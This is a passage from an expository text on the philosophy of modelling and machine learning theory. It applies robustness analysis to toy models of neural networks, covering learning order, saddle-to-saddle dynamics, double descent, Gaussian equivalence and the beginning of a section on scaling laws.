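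In Lehtinen's main example, $C$ is the rise in carbon dioxide, $R$ is the warming scientists have observed, and $R_M$ is future warming. With neural networks, $R$ might be a pattern researchers have measured in networks of moderate size, and $R_M$ a prediction about networks that nobody has trained yet.

Another calculation with invented numbers shows why the link between $C$ and $R_M$ matters. Suppose that evidence for $R$ raises the probability of $C$ from 0.5 to 0.75, and that $R_M$ has probability 0.9 if $C$ is true and 0.3 if it is false. The probability of $R_M$ then rises from $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$ to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. If the link were weaker, so that $R_M$ had probability 0.5 rather than 0.9 when $C$ is true, the same evidence would raise it only from 0.40 to 0.45. On Lehtinen's account, robustness gives the modeler a reason to believe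 that the link is strong, and therefore better grounds for counting the same evidence in favor of $R_M$.

This works only if the modeler has shown that *both* results are robust. Suppose two models give $R$, but only the second has been used to derive $R_M$. $R_M$ may then come from a false assumption peculiar to the second model, in which case the evidence for $R$ does not support $R_M$. Deriving $R_M$ from the first model as well would remove this doubt.

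Agreement would leave another doubt in place if the two models also shared a false auxiliary assumption $A_2$. The evidence would then support $C$ and $A_2$ together. McLoone objects that this is no support at all, because a combination that includes a known falsehood has probability zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Lehtinen replies that, by this standard, scientists could never confirm any idealized model. A modeler may also have good reasons, from outside the derivations, to think that $A_2$ is probably irrelevant. The remaining doubt then weakens the support but does not eliminate it. Lehtinen calls this part of the account only a preliminary outline.

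Harris calls an earlier version of Lehtinen's proposal compelling but asks how well a few models represent all the auxiliary assumptions that a modeler might reasonably have made. If the models differ only in limited ways, it is hard to say how much support their agreement provides. Lehtinen answers that a modeler can gain some support without surveying every possible assumption, because ruling out even one seriously suspect assumption as the source of the result is progress. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody takes that gain to mean that the result is highly probable.

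Indirect support can also disappear if a modeler later derives $R$ without $C$. Evidence for $R$ then no longer supports $C$, and $R_M$ loses the support that came through $C$. Climate scientists test for this with control runs that leave out the rise in carbon dioxide. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C, which is a reason to think that the rise in carbon dioxide causes the warming. A theorist of neural networks can run the same test on a toy model by removing the supposed core assumption and checking whether the result disappears.

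## The order in which different solvable models learn

Removing a supposed core assumption is easiest in models with exact solutions. Several toy models can be solved exactly to find which parts of a task a network learns first. Usually, it learns the strongest parts first. This holds for both kernel regression and deep linear networks, but "strongest" means something different in each. Only deep linear networks show the long plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers often see when they train nonlinear networks.

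### Kernel regression

To follow a linearized network's training on $N$ examples at once, collect the errors on all of them in a list $e$. With squared loss and very small steps,

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\,K e,$$

where $K$ now stands for the table of similarity scores between every pair of examples. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of this table, keep their shape during training and only shrink. If $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of $K/N$ for pattern $i$, the amount of that pattern left in the error obeys $de_i/dt = -\lambda_i e_i$, so

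$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

Jacot and colleagues showed that in infinitely wide networks, the error in component $i$ halves every $\ln 2/\lambda_i$ units of time, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's eigenvalue. Eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1 give half-lives of 0.17, 0.35 and 0.69. The error in every component falls fastest at the beginning, so there is no plateau.

The kernel's eigenvalues set how fast the network learns each component. They depend on the inputs and the architecture, but not on the labels, which determine how much of each component there is to learn. According to the review of earlier work in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), the kernel strongly favors simple functions for common architectures.

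### Deep linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the same problem for a two-layer linear network. It assumes whitened inputs, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, with no correlations between directions. The table of correlations between inputs and outputs then splits into separate components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with a strength $s$. If the starting weights line up with these components, each one learns independently, like the network $f = w_2 w_1 x$ with one weight per layer.

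Each weight there changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error $s - a$, where $a = w_2w_1$ is the amount of the component that the network has learned so far. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

The factor $a$ on the right accounts for the slow start. Solving the equation from a starting value $a_0$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the component:

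$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, a component of strength 4 reaches the halfway point at $t = \ln(3999)/8 \approx 1.04$, one of strength 2 at $t = \ln(1999)/4 \approx 1.90$, and one of strength 1 at $t = \ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45$.

The two-layer network learns its components in the same order as kernel regression with eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1, but with less overlap between them. When the network has learned half of its strongest component, it has learned only 3% of the second and 1% of the third, compared with 29% and 16% for kernel regression. Smaller starting weights increase this difference. Reducing $a_0$ to $10^{-6}$ delays the three halfway points to 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91, but each component still takes exactly as long to go from 10% to 90% learned, so the error curve becomes a series of plateaus with steep drops between them.

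Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later trained a two-layer linear network to predict the properties of living things, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. Before it learns the finer distinction, the network temporarily raises its estimate that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are like canaries but not yet how they differ. The paper proves that a single-layer network never makes this kind of error, because its prediction of each property moves steadily toward the right value.

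### What counts as strong

The same paper also compared the learning speeds of single-layer and two-layer networks. With whitened inputs, the amount that a single-layer network has learned of a component, starting from zero, is

$$b(t) = s\left(1 - e^{-t}\right).$$

The strength $s$ sets a component's final value but not its learning speed, so the network reaches the halfway point of every component at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Kernel regression predicts the same, because a single-layer linear network is kernel regression with the kernel $x^\top x'$. The eigenvalues of this kernel are the variances of the inputs, and whitening makes them all equal.

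| Model | Strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, eigenvalue equal to strength | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Single-layer linear network, whitened inputs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two-layer linear network, whitened inputs, $a_0 = 0.001$ | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |

*Time at which each model has learned half of a component.*

The first and third rows agree only because the example gives the eigenvalues and the input-output correlations the same values, and in general they differ. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each determine a separate output. Input A has a variance of 4 and a true slope of 0.25, while input B has a variance of 1 and a true slope of 3. The correlation with the output, which is the variance times the slope, is 1 for A and 3 for B. A single-layer network learns half of A's slope at $t = 0.17$ and half of B's at $t = 0.69$. A two-layer network that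 starts from $a_0 = 0.001$ does so at $t = 2.76$ for A and $t = 1.33$ for B. The single-layer network learns A first because A has the larger variance, and the two-layer network learns B first because B has the larger correlation with its output.

### Teacher-student plateaus and the structure of the target

Nonlinear teacher-student models also have plateaus, which can arise even when no part of the task is stronger than another. Suppose the teacher and student each add up two ReLU neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If the student's neurons have the same weights, they receive the same gradient and so stay identical. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove this for any two units in the same layer, whatever the nonlinear function.

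With Gaussian inputs, two identical student neurons do best by both pointing halfway between the teacher's directions, which leaves about 13% of the original squared error. This point is a saddle. A small initial difference $d_0$ between the student's neurons grows roughly as $d_0e^{\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is a constant set by the shape of the loss around the saddle. The student therefore stays on a plateau near the saddle for a time proportional to $\ln(1/d_0)$, until its neurons have separated enough for each to match a different teacher neuron. It learns what the teacher's neurons have in common before it learns how they differ.

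*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two-neuron ReLU students whose output weights adjust instantly to their best values. If the teacher's two output weights have the same sign, every student eventually matches the teacher. If the signs are opposite, some students get permanently stuck with both neurons on the same teacher neuron. Theorists usually draw the teacher's weights at random, which hides this dependence on the teacher. In experiments with larger networks, students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons were as different as possible, less often when its weights were random, and least often when the neurons were very similar.

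The target can also impose an order of its own. Simon and colleagues include multi-index models among the solvable settings of deep learning. In these models the output depends on only a few directions in the input, and a single-index model is the case with one direction. Suppose that every input is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the target is

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2.$$

The target's two terms, $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$, have the same variance. For a hidden neuron with small weights $w$, the first-order push on each weight $w_j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. So $w_1$ starts growing immediately, but $w_2$ does not. The next-order push on $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$ times the average of $y\,x_1x_2$, which is 1, so the network can begin to learn $x_1x_2$ once it has begun to learn $x_1$.

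If the target is $x_1 + x_2x_3$ instead, learning the first term does not help with the second. The weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ can grow only in proportion to each other, and both start near zero, so training goes through a long plateau. Kernel regression learns $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ equally fast, because for these inputs the kernel of a fully connected network has the same eigenvalue for every product of two inputs. The order in which the network itself learns the terms depends on how they are connected, which neither variance nor correlation with the output measures.

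### Stages in other architectures

Zhang and colleagues give a common account of staged learning in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. The best solution available to a narrow network is still a point of zero gradient, typically a saddle, in a wider network of the same type. Training can move from the saddle for one effective unit to the saddle for two, and so on. Each stage adds a component in linear networks, a kink in the function in ReLU networks, a filter in convolutional networks, and a head in attention models. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a sequence, and a head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer.

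The reason that units join one at a time is not the same everywhere. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because stronger components grow faster. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the cause is the starting weights. There the growth of each head resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at $t = 999$, when the second has reached only 0.004. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 250.

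Zhang and colleagues checked this difference in simulations. When they made all the components of the data equally strong, the plateaus between stages disappeared in linear networks but only became shorter in linear attention. Adding units had little effect in linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because it brought the largest random starting weights closer together. These two interventions could show whether the data or the starting weights produced a staircase-shaped loss curve in a real network, which the curve alone does not show.

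The analysis of how networks move between saddles covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages. Networks that use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, behave like linear networks at first but probably do not go on to visit a series of saddles.

More recent proofs cover ReLU networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small weights leave the saddle at zero. Along the fastest way out, one component dominates the weight matrix of each of the deeper layers, and this dominance increases with depth. The paper suggests but does not prove that later stages follow the same pattern. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that training moves from saddle to saddle when the training inputs are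 at right angles to one another. The proof also requires conditions on which examples each neuron responds to at the start.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a model with attention. During the first stage, the weights outside the attention block settle into a single dominant component after a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the starting weights. The attention weights meanwhile stay near their initial size, because the first-order push on them is zero. The same logarithm appears in the deep linear formula because both models begin with exponential growth away from a saddle. All three papers assume small starting weights, so their agreement is not evidence about networks that start with large ones.

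### Changing the training rule

Every derivation so far assumes gradient descent. Muon, a training rule that developers used for the language model DeepSeek-V4, works differently. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all of its components have equal size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine a simplified version of Muon in a two-layer linear network. For each component, both weights now grow at the same constant rate until the component is complete. If that rate is 1, then

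$$a(t) = \left(\sqrt{a_0} + t\right)^2,$$

and the network finishes a component of strength $s$ at a time close to $\sqrt{s}$. With $a_0 = 0.001$, it reaches the halfway points for strengths 4, 2 and 1 at 1.38, 0.97 and 0.68. The weakest component now comes first, and training no longer passes near the saddles that cause plateaus.

Gradient descent is therefore a core assumption of the result. This leaves a narrower robust theorem in Weisberg's conditional form. Other things equal, if a linear network or kernel regression trains by gradient descent with very small steps, squared loss and small starting weights, it learns one component of the task sooner than another when the first has both a larger input variance and a stronger correlation with the output. If the two measures rank the components differently, the order depends on the model. The theorem does not include plateaus, because kernel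 regression has none.

### Tests in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues tested the deep linear formula in 2013 on a network with tanh neurons. The task had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, so inputs on nearby branches had similar features. The formula was a reasonable approximation of the network's progress on seven components of differing strength, but they warned that the match was "likely to be problem dependent". Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so a network with small weights is almost linear at first, and they expected the formula to become inaccurate as the weights grew. That is consistent with the later finding that tanh networks learn like linear ones only in the first stage.

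*An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) extends the theory to noisy data, where a network can learn patterns that do not hold for new examples. The labels come from a linear teacher with one or three components, plus random noise that adds many weak components of its own. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the noise components have strengths of up to about 1.71, and a teacher component of strength 3 appears in the data with a strength of 3.25. A linear student starting from $a_0 = 0.001$ reaches the halfway point for this teacher component at $t \approx 1.24$ and for the strongest noise component at about 2.18. Between these times, the student has learned the signal and little of the noise, so this is a good time to stop training. A teacher component weaker than 0.84 leaves no detectable trace in the data.

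Lampinen and Ganguli then trained students with 100 inputs, 50 neurons per hidden layer and 50 outputs, using leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets a small fraction of each negative number through. The students had one or three hidden layers. As in the linear theory, the error fell in stages, reached a plateau when the signal was strong, and then rose on new examples as the student fitted the noise. But the nonlinear students began to overfit earlier than linear ones, especially the deeper students. Lampinen and Ganguli think the likely reason is that components do not stay separate in a nonlinear network, so noise can "stow away" on a strong component that the network has already learned. The order of learning stayed the same, but the components probably did not stay independent, as the exact solution requires. The teacher was still linear, so the experiment does not test whether the order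 holds for nonlinear tasks.

Jacot and colleagues tested the kernel formula on 512 images of handwritten digits. The three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, giving half-lives of about 15, 640 and 890 units of training time. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial function only in the second component and trained networks with hidden layers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential more closely. Narrower networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training. The experiment supports the decay formula for one component but does not test the order in which networks learn several components.

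The most direct test of order on images comes from Dragutinović and colleagues. They added to each handwritten digit a single bright pixel whose position also revealed the correct label, and trained a convolutional network on these images. To see which clue the network relied on, they tested it on digits whose pixel was in the position for a different label. With ordinary gradient descent on random batches of images, the network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than with Muon. With Muon, it ended up relying more on the pixel than on the shape. This matches the linear theory qualitatively, even though the network was nonlinear and the loss was not squared error. To compare the results with the theory, they fitted hypothetical strength curves to the two clues, since neither has a measurable strength in such a network.

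When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger clue, gradient descent learned it first and the advantage reversed. The network trained with Muon then recognized digits better without the pixel. Learning the strongest component first therefore helps only if that component also holds for new data.

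## When several toy models are mathematically one model

Deep linear networks and kernel regression can give different predictions about which component a network learns first, so they are different models. Other toy models look just as different but are the same mathematics in different notation. If two models provably always have the same test error (the error on new examples), any result about test error in one must also hold in the other, whether or not it is true of real networks. Finding the result in the second model therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence that the result is true of real networks.

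Theorems of this kind connect linearized networks, kernel regression, random-feature models and ordinary linear regression. Each connection holds under its own conditions.

### From a linearized network to Gaussian numbers

Training a linearized network with squared loss and small steps is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. If the network has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each update is a combination of the training examples, so the weights stay at zero in directions orthogonal to all the examples. In a linearized network, this result applies to the change in the weights, which starts at zero.

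Kernel regression, in turn, is linear regression on transformed inputs. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, describe it as two steps: the kernel maps each input $x$ to a list of features $\psi(x)$, and a linear fit is then made to those features. The link is that

$$K(x,x') = \psi(x)^\top \psi(x').$$

For example, let $x$ be a single number and let $K(x,x') = (1 + xx')^2$. Multiplying out gives $1 + 2xx' + x^2x'^2$, which is $\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$ for $\psi(x) = (1, \sqrt2\,x, x^2)$. Kernel regression with this $K$ therefore fits a parabola by linear regression on three features. In a linearized network, $\psi(x)$ is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, with one feature per weight.

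A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training changes only the output weights. Its features are $\varphi(w_j^\top x)$ for $j = 1, \dots, p$, where $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function and the $w_j$ are random. Its kernel is an average over those random draws:

$$K_p(x,x') = \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\varphi(w_j^\top x)\,\varphi(w_j^\top x').$$

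As $p$ grows, the average converges to a fixed value. For example, if $\varphi$ returns the sign of its input, $+1$ or $-1$, and $x$ and $x'$ point 60 degrees apart, the average approaches $1/3$, with a typical deviation of 0.09 for 100 features and 0.009 for 10,000. An infinitely wide random-feature model is therefore kernel regression with a fixed kernel.

The remaining difficulty is that the features $\varphi(w_j^\top x)$ are complicated and depend on one another. Gaussian equivalence theorems allow a theorist to replace them with Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers with the same means and covariances. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, where the equivalence holds, this replacement leaves the training and test errors of a very large model unchanged. A prediction is a weighted sum of many features. If no small group of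 them dominates, the sum is close to Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance.

With ReLU neurons, Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1, the replacement is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x) \;\to\; 0.40 + 0.50\,w_j^\top x + 0.30\,z_j,$$

where the $z_j$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The bent part of the ReLU function therefore acts like noise added to a linear feature. This holds when the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions all grow in proportion.

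*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) describes the equivalence as a conjecture that many researchers had observed to hold. Proofs followed, and *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the result to random-feature models with several layers. Wen and colleagues also list certain neural tangent models among the proved cases.

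Hastie and colleagues use the first and last of these connections to justify studying linear regression as a model of neural networks. They linearize the network, then assume that Gaussian inputs with the same covariance would give the same errors. They add that the argument applies only to lazy training.

### Double descent in linear regression

Double descent is a good test of how far these connections turn separate results into one. Statisticians traditionally expected test error to fall and then rise as a model gains parameters, because a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its training examples. In double descent, the error peaks when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples, then falls again. Researchers noticed the pattern in neural networks in the late 2010s, but according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), it first appeared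 in print about three decades earlier.

A case with one training example shows why the error falls again. Let the example have $p$ inputs $x$, each a standard Gaussian number, and a label $y = \beta^\top x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. The smallest weights that fit the example exactly are

$$\hat\beta = \frac{x\,y}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The noise contributes $x\epsilon/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to these weights, and the squared length of that contribution is $\epsilon^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$. With a single input, $x$ may be close to zero, so the noise can produce a very large weight. With ten inputs, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of ten squares and is almost never close to zero, so the squared length of the noise contribution averages one eighth of the noise variance.

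For large problems, Hastie and colleagues derive the whole curve. Let $g = p/N$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Let $S$ be the signal, the sum of the squared true weights, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. If the inputs are independent with equal variance, the excess error, which leaves out the noise in the new labels themselves, is

$$\text{excess} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1,\\[2ex] S\left(1-\dfrac1g\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g > 1.\end{cases}$$

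The table gives values for a signal and noise of 1.

| $g$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error, no penalty | 1 | 9 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| Excess error, best penalty | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The first row has the peak and the second descent. However, a model that always predicts zero has an excess error of exactly 1, and with these values every fit beyond $g = 1$ does worse. The simplest model therefore reproduces the shape of double descent, but its large fits still perform poorly.

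Hastie and colleagues get a different result when all the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden variables that determine the label. In natural versions of that setup, the error keeps falling after the peak and is lowest with infinitely many parameters. Both setups have the peak, but the benefit of a very large model depends on the structure of the data.

The second row of the table adds ridge regularization, a penalty $\delta\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2$ on large weights. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that for independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the best $\delta$ is $p\sigma^2/S$, and that with this $\delta$ more data never increases the average test error. Reading the table from right to left shows a fixed model receiving more data, and its error falls at every step. The paper also gives a case with non-Gaussian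 inputs and uneven noise in which more data increases the error even with the best $\delta$.

### One formula for the kernel models

Kernel regression has a general formula for test error that includes the linear result as a special case. Karkada and colleagues report that statistical physicists and statisticians have derived this formula many times by different methods, for both kernel and linear regression, with essentially the same result each time.

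Write the target function as a sum of the kernel's components with coefficients $v_i$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the kernel's eigenvalue for component $i$. Define

$$\ell_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa},$$

where the positive number $\kappa$ solves

$$\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = N.$$

The number $\ell_i$ is the fraction of component $i$ that the model recovers on average. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) calls it learnability and proves that, without a penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly the number of examples. A kernel can therefore learn one component better only by learning others worse. The excess error is approximately

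$$\text{excess} = \frac{\sum_i (1-\ell_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2}{1 - \frac1N\sum_i \ell_i^2} - \sigma^2.$$

Now suppose that there are $p$ components with equal eigenvalues and no penalty. If $p$ is larger than $N$, all the $\ell_i$ are equal and add up to $N$, so each is $N/p = 1/g$. The sum of their squares is $p/g^2 = N/g$, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{(1-1/g)^2 S + \sigma^2}{1 - 1/g} - \sigma^2 = S\left(1 - \frac1g\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{g-1},$$

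where $S = \sum_i v_i^2$. If $p$ is smaller than $N$, there are too few components for the $\ell_i$ to add up to $N$. As the penalty shrinks to zero, $\kappa$ shrinks with it and every $\ell_i$ approaches 1. The denominator is then $1 - g$, and the excess error is $\sigma^2/(1-g) - \sigma^2 = \sigma^2 g/(1-g)$. Both branches match linear regression exactly.

The general formula also shows when a kernel model's error has a peak. The formula's denominator is close to zero only if about $N$ components have $\ell_i$ near 1 and the rest have $\ell_i$ near 0. If a kernel has 100 components of eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 tiny ones whose eigenvalues add up to 1, and the model is fit without a penalty, dividing by the denominator multiplies the error by 1.9 at 50 examples, 5.5 at 100 and 2.0 at 200. The peak is at 100 examples because there are 100 strong components, even though the model has 100,100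 parameters. The tiny components act like a weak ridge penalty, which keeps the peak finite.

Random-feature models fit the same pattern. Hastie and colleagues analyzed one whose nonlinear function has no linear part. They proved that its error approaches that of linear regression on $p$ Gaussian inputs, regardless of how many inputs the random features are computed from. They also simulated the model with 200 examples and 100 inputs and plotted the results alongside the linear curves. They think this suggests that the linear findings are likely to hold much more generally.

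That inference is reasonable, but it does not make the random-feature model independent evidence for double descent, because the theorem explains why the two models must agree in the limit. The double descent results from linear regression, random-feature models and kernel regression therefore count as nearly one result. Results from linearized networks belong to the same group whenever the same formula applies to their kernel. A possible flaw shared by these models limits how confident we can be in the result, and adding more models from the group would not raise that limit.

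Räz similarly concluded that Weisberg's predator-prey models were "not really independent" but belonged to a single type, because one general proof of the Volterra principle covers them. He recommends looking for a general model when several models share a mathematical framework, give the same formal result and reach it by similar derivations. In such cases, he treats robustness analysis as a way to discover the general theorem.

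Räz does not see this as a loss, since a general model rests on fewer idealizations than its special cases, explains why they worked, and shows where the result stops holding. The kernel formula does all three for double descent, because it does not require equal eigenvalues and gives a condition for the peak. Räz expected such unification to fail when models come from different frameworks, such as differential equations and simulations of individual animals. Gaussian equivalence goes somewhat further than he expected by connecting a nonlinear network of random neurons to a table of Gaussian numbers.

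### What deep networks add

None of these theorems covers a deep network that learns its features, so evidence about such networks has to come from experiments. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in various deep-learning tasks, both as the network grew and as training went on. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, it occurs in convolutional networks, transformers and ResNets (a common type of deep image network) trained without early stopping or regularization.

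These experiments add more than another kernel model could, because deep networks change their features during training, and the ResNet in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* used cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use, instead of squared loss. By Lehtinen's disconfirmation rule, double descent does not depend on fixed features or squared loss. The experiments are also observations of networks close to those used in practice.

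The linear formula also predicts that the peak grows with the noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) tested a ResNet on a standard set of small photographs, after replacing 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. More noise raised the peak and moved it toward larger networks, because fitting the wrong labels takes more parameters. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) typically found that error fell as networks grew, and that double descent appeared only with more label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no double descent over the course of training, at any network width, when less than 2.5% of the labels were random.

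Regularization has the predicted effect too. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues report that a well-tuned ridge penalty also made test performance improve steadily in random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that averaging the predictions of several networks can also remove the peak. So weak regularization is a core assumption of the result, along with noisy data that the model can only just fit.

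These conditions limit how much double descent matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and image transformers improve with size. They suggest that the usual regularization, including early stopping and the randomness of small-batch training, may explain its absence.

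One of the best-known early demonstrations of double descent is also open to doubt. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reexamined the 2019 experiments that popularized it. On handwritten digits, the second descent began exactly where the experimenters had changed how they set the starting weights, so it may be an artifact of that change. The paper did find double descent on photographs as the number of hidden neurons grew.

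### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

Gaussian equivalence also has limits, which show how one shared assumption can hide another. Wen and colleagues studied random-feature models in which the numbers of features and examples grow with the square of the input dimension. With that much data, a model can learn both linear functions and products of two inputs.

The Gaussian replacement model gives identical predictions for two targets. One is a random polynomial, which spreads its variation over a huge number of products of inputs. The other is a single-index target, which depends on only one direction $u$ in the input. In simulations with 50 input dimensions and 1,250 examples, the Gaussian model was correct for the random polynomial under every loss tested. For the single-index target, it was correct only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared.

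A simplified version of their argument explains the failure. Suppose the single-index target is $(G^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$, where $G = u^\top x$ is a standard Gaussian. A model that learns this target puts a large weight on a single direction, so its prediction is no longer a sum of many small contributions and does not become Gaussian. The target has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, and squared error depends only on the mean and variance of its distribution. However, $(G^2-1)/\sqrt2$ is positive only 32% of the time, while a standard Gaussian is positive half the time. A loss that counts wrong signs, as in classification, therefore gives different results for the two.

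Wen and colleagues repair the theory by adding a small number of non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian ones. In the setting they studied, they prove that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors for many targets and losses.

This failure matters for robustness analysis because the assumptions of squared loss and Gaussian features hide each other's flaws. In these experiments, a modeler who kept squared loss and changed only the feature distribution would find the same errors, and might conclude that the Gaussian assumption was harmless. Its effect appears only when the loss changes too. Robustness analysis usually varies assumptions one at a time, so it can miss a flaw of this kind.

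Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks can learn single-index targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because the networks learn the relevant direction. Gaussian equivalence can therefore fail on the same targets that make feature learning worthwhile.

### Tracing what the models share

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they compare climate models. Modeling centers borrow code from one another, so two models with different names may contain the same ocean component or the same treatment of clouds. Researchers trace which models descend from which and look for models that make similar errors. Some then give closely related models less weight when they combine predictions.

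Toy models of neural networks inherit assumptions rather than code. Theorists can sometimes prove that two toy models are related, whereas a climate scientist might have to infer that two climate models are related from their similar errors. Where no theorem exists, the next best check is to list the assumptions that each family of toy models makes in its usual exact results.

| Family | Squared loss | Gaussian-like data | Infinitely small steps | Infinite size | Fixed features |
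|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Yes | No, independent inputs are enough | No | Yes, for the simple error formula | Yes |
| Random-feature models | Usually | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel regression | Yes | Yes, for test error | No | Yes, for test error | Yes |
| Linearized networks | Yes | Yes, for test error | Only for the course of training | Usually very wide | Yes |
| Deep linear networks | Yes | No, but usually whitened | Yes | No | No |
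| Teacher-student models | Usually | Yes | Often | Often | Only in the lazy regime |
| Synthetic languages | No | No | No | No | No |

*Assumptions behind the usual results for each family of toy models.*

The theorems connect only the top four families, all of which assume fixed features and depend heavily on simple data. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) note in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* that exact results for a specified kernel and data distribution are rare. In high dimensions, the main exceptions assume data that vary equally in every direction.

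Deep linear networks can learn features, so their agreement with kernel regression is stronger evidence than agreement among the top four models in the table. Synthetic-language models make none of the five assumptions, so if a transformer trained on a synthetic language behaves as a kernel formula predicts, that agreement rules out more rival explanations than agreement between any other pair.

Even that comparison covers only the assumptions someone thought to list. Almost every result in the table also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which is often untrue when networks are in use.

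## Why many toy models agree on power-law scaling

When developers train a family of networks on more and more data, the loss on new examples usually falls along a smooth curve, called a neural scaling law:

$$L(n) = E + B\,n^{-c}.$$

Here $n$ is the amount of data, $E$ is the loss that remains however much data is used, and the exponent $c$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as $n$ grows. Curves of the same form describe the effect of more weights or more computation. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers fit such curves to small training runs and extrapolate them to forecast how well a larger run will perform.

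Theorists have derived power-law scaling from kernel regression, word frequencies, the geometry of data and crowding inside a network's layers. Many of these derivations assume that the data follow a power law, so their agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

### Power law in, power law out

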